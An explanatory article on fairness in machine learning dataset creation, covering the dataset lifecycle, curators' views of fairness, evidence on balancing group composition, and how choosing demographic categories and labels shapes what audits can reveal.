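# Fairness in Dataset Creation: Composition and the Practices of Producing and Maintaining Data

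## How a training dataset is made, and three ways it can be fair

A training dataset is a collection of examples from which a machine learning model learns a task. Fairness in dataset creation concerns whether the dataset, and the work of making and maintaining it, treat people justly. Most discussion has focused on composition, or what a finished dataset contains, and especially on how many examples it has of each group of people. A smaller literature covers the practices behind the contents: who chose the categories, where the examples came from, who labelled them and for what pay, and who maintains the dataset once it is public.

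For a model that estimates age from faces, each training example would be a photograph and the age of the person in it. The age is the target label, the value the model has to predict. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal settings to bring its predictions closer to the labels. If the labels for one group are five years too high, the model will tend to overestimate that group's ages.

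An evaluation dataset looks like a training dataset, but developers keep its examples out of training and use them afterwards to measure how well the model does on new photographs. A score on the training photographs would mean little, because the model could do perfectly on them by memorising them. If the evaluation data is flawed, it can hide the harm that flawed training data has done to the model. Suppose an evaluation dataset has 2,000 faces, 100 of them of people over 70, and the model is off by 12 years on average for the over-70s and by 4 years for everyone else. The average error is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 12 = 4.4 years. Anyone who reads only that figure will not learn that the error is three times as large for people over 70 as for everyone else, and if the dataset had no one over 70 in it, no further analysis of it could uncover the problem.

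### The dataset lifecycle

Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, divided the dataset lifecycle into five stages borrowed from software engineering: requirements, design, implementation, testing (or evaluation) and maintenance. For accountability, they wanted someone with a clear responsibility at each stage to write down what the team decided and why, so that others could question the decision later.

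In a hypothetical example, a small team wants software that estimates customers' ages at a self-service till, so that staff have to check fewer people buying alcohol.

At the requirements stage, the team asks whether it needs data at all, who will use the data and on whom, and what properties the data must have. These decisions already affect fairness. The team may require similar error for men and women and for people with light and dark skin, or it may settle for a low error overall. It may also decide that only ages 16 to 30 matter much, since nobody would mistake a 60-year-old for a child. In that case, a shortage of older faces does no harm at the till, but it could do a lot of harm if somebody later reuses the photographs to build something else.

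In the design stage, the team decides how to meet the requirements. Hutchinson and colleagues compare this to programming, where a requirement might be that a function return a sorted list and a design decision would be which sorting method to use. The team has to choose its taxonomy, the set of attributes and categories used to classify people. For example, it decides how many skin-tone categories to use and who assigns them. It also decides whether to record the age in a person's passport or the age that strangers guess, and whether to copy photographs from the web or pay volunteers who agree to take part. Hutchinson and colleagues want the requirements settled before design begins, because people tend to adjust them to fit a dataset that already exists.

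The next stage is implementation, when the team collects the photographs, labels them and packages the result. This stage involves many more people. The people in the photographs are the data subjects. Data workers are paid to collect, label and check the data, often through a data vendor, a company that supplies data or labour. The workers who assign labels are called annotators. The team may also run into problems it didn't plan for. For example, the vendor might find few dark-skinned volunteers in its city, so the team fills the gap with stills from films. Or three annotators might guess the age of one face as 24, 25 and 31. The average is 26.7 and the median is 25, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the guesses.

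During evaluation, the team checks the dataset against its requirements. If the team follows Hutchinson and colleagues, it then does adversarial testing, which is a search for unforeseen harms. A tester might notice that most photographs of under-18s show school uniforms, so a model could learn to recognise uniforms instead of young faces. The tester might also find that the image files still record where each volunteer was standing.

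Maintenance starts once the dataset is in use. A volunteer asks the team to delete her picture, and web links stop working. New phone cameras smooth everybody's skin, so the old photographs no longer resemble the images the till receives. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that money for creating a dataset is easier to find than money for upkeep, and conclude that a team should not create a dataset if it can neither pay for the upkeep nor accept the risks of neglecting it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes maintenance as the often forgotten phase.

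A team may have to return to earlier stages. After the discovery about school uniforms, the team would go back to design, and perhaps to its requirements.

### What 30 curators meant by a fair dataset

The people who make these decisions are curators. To learn what fairness means to them in practice, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 of them between November 2023 and March 2024, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Every participant had already curated at least one dataset with fairness as an aim, mostly of language or images. The researchers imposed no definition of fairness and asked the participants for their own. Zhao and colleagues, who presented the study at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, drew three dimensions of fairness from the answers:

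- Composition: the data represents people and places in their diversity.
- Process: data subjects and data workers receive equitable pay, and curators receive recognition for their work.
- Release: the data is transparent and openly accessible.

Consent also fits under process. The short definition leaves it out, but the study ends by recommending that curators put the agency and consent of data subjects at the centre.

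For the age estimator, composition includes the share of the training photographs that show dark-skinned people of about 20. Process covers whether the volunteers understood what they were agreeing to and what the annotators earned. Release covers whether outsiders can obtain the photographs and read how the team gathered them. These goals can conflict. Opening the photographs to everyone makes the release fairer but exposes the volunteers. One participant in the study worked on a clinical dataset and then learned that French privacy law prohibited releasing it. Another thought scraping the web might be the most efficient route, whereas getting diverse data ethically was "really hard and really expensive".

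Zhao and colleagues sort the participants' difficulties by stage of the dataset lifecycle. Difficulties in requirements and design mostly concern composition and process, while those in implementation involve all three dimensions. In evaluation they mainly concern composition and release. In maintenance they mainly concern release, although a dataset can also become unbalanced when links to some of its images stop working.

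The study sorts the other pressures, which affect every stage, into five levels. Individual contributors find it hard to assess how their own points of view affect the data. The discipline of machine learning rewards new models more than new datasets. Organisations provide too little money, and some treat fairness as marketing. Regulation differs between countries, and curators often lack the training to interpret it. Society has no settled definition of fairness, and wealthy institutions have disproportionate influence over which definition prevails.

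How much weight can all this bear? The researchers contacted 204 people. Of these 95 did not reply, 51 declined and 28 did not qualify, which leaves about one in seven. Nineteen of the 30 participants were in North America and eight in Europe, with one each in Latin America and the Caribbean, Western Africa and Southern Asia. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this skew and warn that their findings may not be representative. The tilt towards universities seems at least as important: 23 participants worked at one and only four in industry, so the study has little to offer on how companies build the datasets behind commercial products. (Sony Research paid for the study and several of its authors worked at Sony AI, but only the team members from Arizona State University conducted the interviews, and the others saw transcripts without names.)

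Interviews can reveal problems that curators face, including many that leave no trace in a finished dataset or the article announcing it, but they cannot establish how common those problems are. Seven of the 30 participants raised concerns about fair labour practices, which does not mean that 23% of curators have such concerns. The other 23 participants may have had them too, since the conversations were open-ended and the follow-up questions varied. The study also did not measure the datasets. When a curator reports that a shortage of local photographers skewed a collection, that is an informed judgement, but the size of the skew and any harm it caused remain unknown.

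The study's design is also somewhat circular. Zhao and colleagues based their questions on problems raised in earlier publications, and they took their first list of themes for sorting the answers from the same literature. They asked every participant about challenges and about a time when fairness required a sacrifice. They reasonably present their results as empirical support for the earlier work, but the agreement would be more convincing if participants had raised these topics unprompted.

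### How new the complaint is

Zhao and colleagues complain that the literature on the challenges of making fair datasets lacks a holistic framing that covers "not only the composition of datasets, but the practices of producing and maintaining them". Researchers had not neglected the practices themselves. Four years earlier, in *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) made almost the same complaint, contrasting the effort that went into the statistical properties of training data with the little attention given to how and why people create datasets, and whose values guide them. Scheuerman is an author of both papers.

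By then, other papers had covered parts of this subject. In *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), Paullada, Raji and colleagues surveyed criticism of how researchers collect, annotate, document, distribute and reuse data, and warned that a narrow effort to make datasets more representative might miss the general point. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton studied the documentation of more than a hundred computer vision datasets and found that their creators valued efficiency over care, and work on models over work on data. The lifecycle of Hutchinson and colleagues already included maintenance, although it addressed accountability more than fairness.

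Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, went further and argued that the word "bias" is part of the problem. One of their cases is Facebook's "real name" policy. In 2015 an algorithm rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous users in North America, and the company cancelled their accounts. In the paper's view, describing this as a gap in composition, with too few Indigenous names in the data, is not wrong, but it leaves out the questions of who decides what a real name is and whether the policy should exist. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) raises a similar concern about outsourced data work in Venezuela and Argentina, where clients used task instructions to impose their own ways of interpreting the data.

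The closest forerunner is *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with the interview study. It gives recommendations for evaluation datasets of images of people and groups compensation, accessibility of data and diversity under justice. These correspond closely to process, release and composition. Interviews with curators were not new either, since Zhao and colleagues credit Orr and Crawford with a study of 18 of them.

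The narrower claim still holds that the earlier works each covered some of the practices, usually as criticism or guidance, while the interview study put the three dimensions and the whole lifecycle into one scheme and filled it with curators' own accounts. The emphasis on composition also continues. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), many of the examples practitioners gave of fairness problems in their work were about the quality, balance and representativeness of data.

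### Causing unfair contents and being unfair

Writers who call for more attention to how datasets are made often conflate two claims that need different support. The causal claim is that certain practices produce unfair contents. For example, a careless taxonomy or a narrow pool of annotators leads to data that serves some groups badly. The moral claim is that a practice can wrong people whatever the data contains.

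Settling the causal claim requires evidence, ideally from a comparison in which one practice changes and the others stay the same. A comparison close to this exists for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Researchers rebuilt part of it by following the original documented procedure, but Paullada and colleagues report that the new version had different statistical properties. Most of the difference came from how the builders combined several annotators' answers into one label. So a practice that seems like a technical detail can change a dataset considerably. The researchers did not examine whether such changes disadvantage a particular group.

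The moral claim depends on what people owe one another. Andrews and colleagues mention attempts to correct racial bias in data by soliciting homeless people of colour. Such an effort could fully correct the data's composition and still take advantage of people in a weak position to refuse. Miceli and colleagues raise this kind of concern when they ask where curators harvest the "missing faces", and under what conditions. Conversely, the team with the age estimator might recruit well-paid and well-informed volunteers, all from one university town and nearly all aged 20, and produce a dataset that is useless for anyone older.

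The moral claim does not depend on the causal one. Better pay for annotators may yield better labels, but if it didn't, their complaint about their wages would be just as strong. Arguing that curators should pay annotators properly because it improves the labels makes the case for fair pay depend on the result of an experiment.

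## Composition: why it came first and how far balancing groups goes

Researchers first treated a dataset's fairness as a question about its composition, probably mainly because anyone with a copy of a dataset can measure its composition, while the file rarely records the practices behind it. If every photograph in a collection of faces is labeled for skin tone and gender, a short program can calculate the share of dark-skinned women. The person running it doesn't need to know who took the photographs, who chose the labels or what the annotators earned.

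Counting also suits the statistical definitions of fairness common in machine learning research. Under equalized odds, a model is fair if it makes each kind of error at the same rate in every group. Disparate impact is the rate at which a disadvantaged group gets the favourable prediction, divided by the rate for a privileged group. Researchers often treat a ratio below 0.8, a threshold from employment law, as a sign of possible discrimination. Both calculations need a group label for each example, and once those labels exist, counting the groups takes little extra work. If the counts are uneven, the obvious remedy is to add examples of the scarce groups or drop some of the others, which a team can do without rethinking its categories, annotators or product.

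### From an audit to a remedy

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial programs that classify people in photographs as male or female. It first examined two existing evaluation datasets and found that light-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience. Dark-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a benchmark of their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Dark-skinned women made up 21.3% of it. The programs had these error rates, in per cent:

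| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The portraits from African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were comparable in quality to the European ones, and found much the same pattern. Microsoft's program misclassified only dark-skinned women in those portraits.

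The audit established that the products made far more errors on one group than on the others, and that the usual benchmarks were poorly suited to revealing this. It did not test whether unbalanced training data makes models unfair. The companies' documentation did not mention what training data they had used, and Buolamwini and Gebru did not train models of their own. They only suggested that certain facial geometries or ways of presenting gender might have been scarce in the training data. The results for Face++ are also hard to explain by skin tone alone, since it made fewer errors on darker men than on lighter women.

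Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) write in *Representation Matters* that after the audit, companies collected more examples from the groups their models served badly, and that overall accuracy often rose as well.

Collecting more data was also a popular remedy among product teams. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) surveyed 267 people who worked on machine learning products. Of the 21% who said their team had tried to fix a fairness problem in a product, 73% said the team had collected more training data, making it the most common remedy. That 73% is only about 41 of 56 people, and the sample may not represent the industry because the survey reached people through contacts who passed it on. The figure also doesn't show whether collecting more data worked.

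At the time, most research on fair machine learning took the training data as given and adjusted the model, so these teams were in one respect ahead of the literature. But Holstein and colleagues also interviewed 35 practitioners, some of whom had found it hard to add the data they needed. Customers of one image-captioning product complained that it misidentified celebrities from certain countries. The team could not easily add the right photographs because nobody on it knew what those celebrities looked like. An engineer working on essay-scoring software needed high-scoring essays by African American students, but the team that collected the data found very few, a shortage that a count of all essays by African American students would not have revealed.

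### The frame persists

Work from 2025 still starts by counting the people in each demographic group. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, call the demographic makeup of a training dataset "a decisive factor" in how fair a gender classifier is. They gave face datasets two scores that anyone can compute from the finished file. Inclusivity is the average proportion of the expected age, gender and race groups that appear at all. Diversity is the size of the smallest combination of age, gender and race divided by the size of the largest.

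Bahiru and colleagues then assembled BalancedFace, a collection of real photographs that balances 189 such combinations, and trained the same kind of model on it and on two older datasets. With BalancedFace, the largest gap between racial groups in the rate of correct classification fell by more than half, while overall accuracy dropped slightly. That model recognised 72% of Black women as women, against 65% and 55% for the models trained on the older datasets. However, the researchers split each dataset into its own training and test photographs, so the three models were apparently tested on different faces, which may account for part of the improvement.

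Proposals for regulation rely on the same idea. Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, want regulators to limit the mix of data categories in training data. They see agreement among researchers that fairness depends "fundamentally on the composition and coverage of training data".

Fewer researchers have asked how data becomes unbalanced. For *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) searched eight conferences and Google Scholar, mostly for the years 2018 to 2022. They found about 1,000 papers on fairness, of which about 300 dealt with a specific stage of building a model. Many of these described unbalanced or noisy data, and many offered ways to compensate by reweighting examples, generating new ones or adjusting the model. Few identified, measured or corrected the faults in collection that had produced the data. Interview studies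 did more to uncover these faults, but often lacked the technical detail needed to connect them to a model's behaviour.

Black and colleagues also ran an exercise with 37 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one machine learning course. After a lecture on how decisions at each stage can cause harm, the students worked in teams to explain a harmful system and propose a remedy. Several teams blamed biased data and recommended collecting more comprehensive data. Black and colleagues consider such answers correct but too general to act on.

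### What more examples can buy

Rolf and colleagues worked out how much a group should gain when it has more of the training examples. They measure performance by loss, a number that is higher the worse a model's predictions are. For a group *g*, they assume that the loss follows approximately this law:

$$\text{loss}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the number from all groups. The $n_g$ term shrinks as the curators add examples from the group, while the $n$ term shrinks as they add examples from any group, because some of what a model learns from one group carries over to the rest. The last term, $\delta_g$, is a floor on the loss that stays the same however much data they collect. σ and τ set how much each source of data matters to the group, and the exponents $p$ and $q$ set how quickly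 the loss falls.

If a team trains a separate model for each group, other groups' examples don't help, and τ in the formula is zero. If group membership has nothing to do with the task, and the model handles this correctly, σ is zero and only the total number of examples matters.

In an invented example without the middle term, a group's loss is its floor plus 1/√(its number of examples). The dataset has 10,000 examples, and the floor is 0.02 for group A and 0.08 for group B.

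| Examples from A | Examples from B | Loss for A | Loss for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.112 | 0.081 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.060 |
| 204 | 9,796 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.000 |

Moving from 90/10 to 50/50 cuts the gap by about a quarter, from 0.081 to 0.060. The remaining 0.060 is the difference between the floors, and it would remain even with ten million balanced examples. The curators could eliminate the gap by keeping only 204 examples from group A, but B would gain almost nothing compared with the balanced dataset, and A's loss would rise from 0.034 to 0.090.

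The floors may differ because annotators mislabel one group more often, or because the target label is a poor measure of what matters for that group. Counting examples would not reveal either problem. Rolf and colleagues assume that the task is well specified and the evaluation is meaningful for every group. They warn that when a system fails people because of how it measures them, more thorough data collection alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

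Under this law, equal shares do not always give the lowest average loss. If group B makes up 10% of the population in the invented case, the formula that Rolf and colleagues derive puts B's best share of the training data at about 19%, well short of half but nearly twice its share of the population. More generally, if groups differ only in size, the allocation with the lowest average loss gives the smallest groups more than their population share, because a group's first examples reduce its loss the most.

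Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets, covering pictures of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes. They kept the size of the training data fixed and varied the subgroup allocation, the fraction of examples from each group. Overall performance got much worse when a group almost disappeared. In the skin lesion data, for instance, the loss rose sharply once patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the examples. Across the middle range of allocations, the overall loss hardly changed, although the losses of individual groups could still change considerably. Curators can therefore often improve results for a badly served group with little effect on the average.

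The law describes the general trends well, but the fitted numbers are unstable. For the book reviews, the estimated floor was 0.41 for history and practically zero for fantasy, but the fantasy estimate had a standard deviation of 0.72, so a team could not use that fit to tell whether the two floors differ.

The instability also matters for planning. Rolf and colleagues drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre and used it to recommend a mix for a larger collection. On average, the recommended mixes did better for the worse-served genre than either equal shares or population shares. But when they repeated this ten times for a collection of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

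### Groups that gain nothing from a larger share

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, examined why changing a group's share of the training data affects a model's accuracy for some groups but not others. They used four datasets: handwritten digits coloured red or green, chest X-rays, pictures of skin lesions, and online comments. For each, they trained a model on a random part of the data, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on eleven datasets of equal size in which a chosen group's share went from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They averaged the results over nine runs and fitted a straight line to the group's accuracy against its share.

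On the three real-world datasets, the slopes of these lines ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means a gain of about 14 percentage points as the share rises from 0% to 100%. The chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. But the skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if the fine-tuning data included none of them.

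Alloula and colleagues found that none of three plausible factors consistently predicted which groups would gain most: being scarce in the initial training data, being served badly by the initial model, or having mostly examples with the same label. Patients with support devices, for example, made up less than a fifth of the initial chest X-ray data, but the model's loss on them did not fall as their share increased.

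Their own explanation is the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its latent representation, and the network's last layer makes the prediction from that list. If X-rays of old and young patients with the same diagnosis produce similar lists, a last layer fine-tuned on young patients should also work for old patients, and extra X-rays of old patients add little. If the lists are very different, the last layer needs enough examples of both groups.

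The coloured digits show this most clearly. The model classified digits as odd or even, a task where colour is irrelevant, and it did well on a colour that was missing from its fine-tuning data. But when the groups were digits below five and digits above five, which have different shapes, accuracy on either group fell sharply as its share of the data shrank.

Alloula and colleagues also proved a theorem that covers part of the hypothesis. They measure separation by the total variation distance, which is 0 if two groups have identically distributed representations and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. They compare people with the same true label, so that a difference in how common a disease is does not count as separation. Let ε be the largest such distance for any label. If two models differ only in the group shares of their fine-tuning data, then for each group:

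$$|\text{change in group accuracy}| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{change in overall accuracy}|$$

With ε = 0.02 and a change of one percentage point in overall accuracy, no group's accuracy can change by more than five points. The theorem assumes a task with two possible labels, a fixed representation and a single test population for both models. It guarantees that shares matter little when the separation is small, but not that they matter a lot when it is large.

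The limit can also be very loose. The average distance between low and high digits was 0.17, and between red and green digits it was about 0.085. The smaller distance would still allow accuracy to change by 17 points, although accuracy on the two colours was roughly constant. The practical support for the hypothesis therefore comes more from the experiments than from the theorem. Groups with more separated representations tended to be more sensitive to their share of the training data. When Alloula and colleagues retrained the whole network or trained it from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33, which is fairly weak, to 0.93.

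They also tried to show that separation causes the sensitivity. They pushed the groups' representations closer together during the initial training, which reduced the separation by about 13%, and the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. The slope was already tiny, and they rightly call this evidence preliminary.

Even when a group's share was 0% in the main experiments, the model had also been trained on that group earlier, because the initial training used a random part of the same data, including old patients. When Alloula and colleagues let the whole network change or trained from scratch, the effects on loss were up to ten times as steep. Their results therefore give little support for leaving a group out altogether.

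A further test used two large radiology models, each already trained on more than a million images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points. These groups are coarse, however, and balancing more specific ethnic groups might matter even if balancing white and non-white patients does not. Alloula and colleagues also worry that people could misuse their findings to avoid investing in data about marginalised groups.

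### More data from somewhere else

These experiments moved examples around within one source of data. A curator who wants more patients from a minority group usually has to find them at another hospital, which may have different equipment, records and patients. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied this with records from 12 US hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 intensive care patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group.

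The increase in a group's share of the data had no statistically significant relationship with the change in accuracy for that group. At one hospital, adding data from any of the other hospitals improved accuracy for white and Black patients but reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Choosing additional patients who were statistically similar to the hospital's own did not reliably help either.

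Accuracy was more closely related to what Tan and colleagues call mean discrepancy, the difference between how often the model predicts an outcome for a group and how often it occurs. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since a model that predicts an outcome for 30% of a group when it happens to 20% must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. Still, the relationship suggests why outside data can do harm. Patients from a hospital where the outcome is more common may lead the model to predict it too often. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining added data with calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities after training to better match observed frequencies.

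Curators can also generate the missing examples. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) produced 150,000 images of artificial people with nearly even shares of age, race and gender labels. Their generator had learned from existing, heavily skewed face datasets. Faces from the rarest combinations of labels tended to resemble one another too closely, and the researchers had to filter out some of the near-duplicates. Similar faces count fully toward a group's share of the dataset, but a model will learn less from them than from the same number of varied ones.

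### Where balancing helps

Balancing has had its best results where a group is correlated with a label. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested several methods on four common benchmarks and judged each model by its lowest accuracy on any group. Ordinary training reached 73.5% on average. Cutting every group down to the size of the smallest raised this to 78.8%, close to the 80.5% of the best specialised method.

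In one of the benchmarks, CelebA, the model must decide whether a celebrity has blond hair. In the training data, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model that treats a man's face as evidence against blond hair can do well on average but will tend to fail on blond men. Idrissi and colleagues define a group as a combination of label and attribute, such as blond men or women who are not blond. The smallest of the four groups had 1,387 images, and after they cut the others to that size, gender no longer predicted hair colour. This removed about 97% of the images, yet accuracy on the group where the model did worst rose from 79.7% to 85.6%.

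This is different from giving men and women equal shares. A dataset could have as many men as women and still keep the misleading pattern if 2% of the men and 24% of the women were blond. Alloula and colleagues say their findings contradict those of Idrissi and colleagues, but the disagreement seems smaller, because Alloula and colleagues varied how many examples came from a group, while Idrissi and colleagues broke the connection between group and label. The essay-scoring engineer's problem was a connection between group and label, because the data had too few African American students with high scores.

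Balancing also seems to help when a group is missing or nearly missing. *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI* tested models that outline the prostate on medical scans. Results for both Black and white patients were best when the training data contained equal numbers of each. The difference in accuracy between the races was statistically significant only for the model trained on no Black patients. But the test included only 32 matched pairs, so it could easily have missed smaller differences.

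*The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* reports a similar pattern in models of normal brain anatomy. An imbalance between the sexes had a small effect, but the effect was two to three times as large at a ratio of 10 to 1 as at 4 to 1. The curve in the invented case follows the same pattern. Group B's loss rises by about 0.017 when the group shrinks from 5,000 examples to 1,000, and by another 0.068 when it shrinks from 1,000 to 100.

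In other studies, balancing helped only partly or made models worse at another task. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* tested a pneumonia detector whose training data was 57% male. Balanced sampling alone left a gap of 0.027 between the sexes in AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Adversarial debiasing, which discourages a model from encoding a patient's sex, reduced the gap to 0.003. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) balanced the data for models that learn from images and their captions. This tended to improve classification but could worsen retrieval, which is matching images with the right text. For face recognition, *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) cites earlier evidence that balancing the number of people or images from each demographic group does little to equalise accuracy, and instead examines how brightly each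 face is lit.

### When to fix the composition

The case for fixing composition is strongest for evaluation data, because there it doesn't depend on how a model learns. Of the 500 people in IJB-A, 4.4%, or 22, were dark-skinned women. A program with a 20% error rate on dark-skinned women would make four or five errors on average in a sample of 22, but by chance it could easily make only one, or as many as eight. That sample is too small to measure the program's error rate for the group. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels also mattered after training, for choosing which version of a model to keep. When they chose by average accuracy instead of using the labels, accuracy on the worst-served group fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method.

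Which training data to add depends on why the model does badly. Suppose the team finds that its age estimator makes larger errors on dark-skinned customers of about 20. If the training data has only a few dozen dark-skinned faces, collecting more is the obvious first step. If it has plenty but nearly all of them are over 40, the model may have learned to treat dark skin as a sign of age. The team then needs young dark-skinned faces, and adding more of the usual ages could make the problem worse.

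If the group is already well represented at every age, the team can retrain the model with half of the group's photographs removed, repeating the test several times to allow for chance. A clear rise in the group's error would suggest that more photographs of the same kind are worth paying for. If the error hardly changes, the team would do better to check whether the recorded ages are right and whether the camera at the till exposes dark skin properly.

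## Taxonomy design: choosing the categories and the target

The team with the age estimator has to decide what counts as dark skin, and who judges it, before it can say that its photographs include few dark-skinned people of about 20. Designing the taxonomy means choosing which attributes to record, which categories each attribute has, and who assigns people to them. The team also has to choose the target label.

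A team has to make these choices before it can measure a dataset's composition. Suppose it has 1,000 photographs of volunteers. If it records skin tone as "light" or "dark", it may find 500 of each and call the dataset balanced. If it uses six tones for the same photographs, it may find only 20 in the darkest category. If the volunteers then choose their own tone instead of leaving it to an annotator, some people near a boundary will move to a different category and the totals will change again.

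### Which attributes to record

A team can trace an error to an attribute only if someone recorded it. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a benchmark of 10,318 images of 1,981 people who consented and were paid. Besides age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, its labels cover hairstyle, facial hair, pose, lighting and the position of 33 points on the body, such as elbows and knees.

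Xiang and colleagues tested face verification, where a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. They set each program to accept only about one in a thousand pairs of different people. In the paper's supplement, they report that one program, FaceNet, recognised 82% of the matching pairs for people who use he/him pronouns, but only 60% for people who use she/her. The gap was 11 percentage points for a second program and two for a third.

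Xiang and colleagues traced the gap to hairstyles, which varied more among the people who use she/her, and they suggest making the model robust to changes of hairstyle. With gender labels alone, the natural remedy would have been to collect more women's faces. Making the model robust to hairstyle seems a better first thing to try, although the evidence is a correlation, since nobody changed the hairstyle while keeping the face the same. On an older dataset of celebrities, the same three programs showed little or no gap between men and women.

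In the other case, skin tone, programs that find people in a picture did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE and on people with lighter skin in another benchmark, FACET. The differences were small. In FHIBE, one widely used program scored 0.92 for the darkest tone and 0.88 for the lightest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In FACET, it scored 0.79 for the darkest and 0.81 for the lightest.

Xiang and colleagues found that this program did better when less of the body was hidden and more of the 33 points were visible. Among FHIBE images with many visible points, performance did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between skin tones. An audit that recorded only skin tone could therefore have reached either conclusion, depending on the benchmark. This explanation is incomplete because a subset of the images is less likely to reveal a small gap, and the FHIBE analysis does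 not show why the order was reversed in FACET.

FHIBE records pronouns instead of gender, and it does not record race. Xiang and colleagues preferred pronouns because people often make them public already, whereas publishing someone's gender identity or sex assigned at birth could put that person at risk. Pronouns may be a poor guide to appearance, but the researchers point out in the supplement that gender and sex aren't reliably visible either.

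Xiang and colleagues preferred ancestry to race because people do not share one system of racial categories, and some countries, such as France, strictly limit the collection of racial data. Subjects chose from the regions and subregions of a United Nations scheme and could pick more than one. The researchers concede that some people don't know their family history, and that ancestry may not match appearance. Ancestry alone also would not reveal that two people with ancestors in Southern Africa may be treated very differently because others see one as Black and the other as white. FHIBE also records skin tone, which partly makes up for this.

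### Which categories each attribute has

A category can be so broad that it hides the people a model serves worst. In an invented test, the age estimator wrongly sends some adults to a member of staff:

| Category | People | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown skin | 800 | 32 | 4% |
| Very dark skin | 200 | 28 | 14% |
| Both merged as "dark" | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Light skin (reference group) | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

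With separate categories, people with very dark skin have an error rate nine points above the reference group's. After the categories are merged, the gap appears to be one point. The composition also looks perfectly balanced, with 1,000 people on each side.

Curators know about this problem but often can't avoid it. One curator interviewed by Zhao and colleagues thought a taxonomy should ideally be as fine as possible, but had to use coarser categories for lack of data and time. Another used "Asia" as a category while acknowledging how varied the region is. Two pointed out that medical data usually records gender as binary, which erases many people's identities.

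The same category name may cover different people in different datasets. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) compared four face datasets that all use the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. They trained a classifier on each dataset's labels, assuming it would learn the rules the annotators had followed, and then had the classifiers label the same faces. On average, each classifier did worse on the other three datasets than on its own, although two did slightly better on some of the others. The drop was largest for the classifier trained on the BFW dataset, which matched 90% of the labels on BFW faces it had not seen but averaged 72% on the other datasets.

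The classifiers agreed more about some people than others. Khan and Fu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black and 0.62 for those labelled White. In datasets with many photographs of each person, some people received conflicting labels in picture after picture, so a few bad photographs do not fully explain the disagreement.

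Khan and Fu also collected photographs of eight ethnic groups. Agreement was nearly complete for Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94) and high for Gambians (0.89). It was much lower for Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and Balochi people (0.35), who live in western South Asia. Khan and Fu suggest that the datasets are consistent about who is Black largely because they contain a narrow, stereotyped range of Black faces. If so, a dataset could contain many faces labelled Black and still be little use for checking how a model treats Ethiopians.

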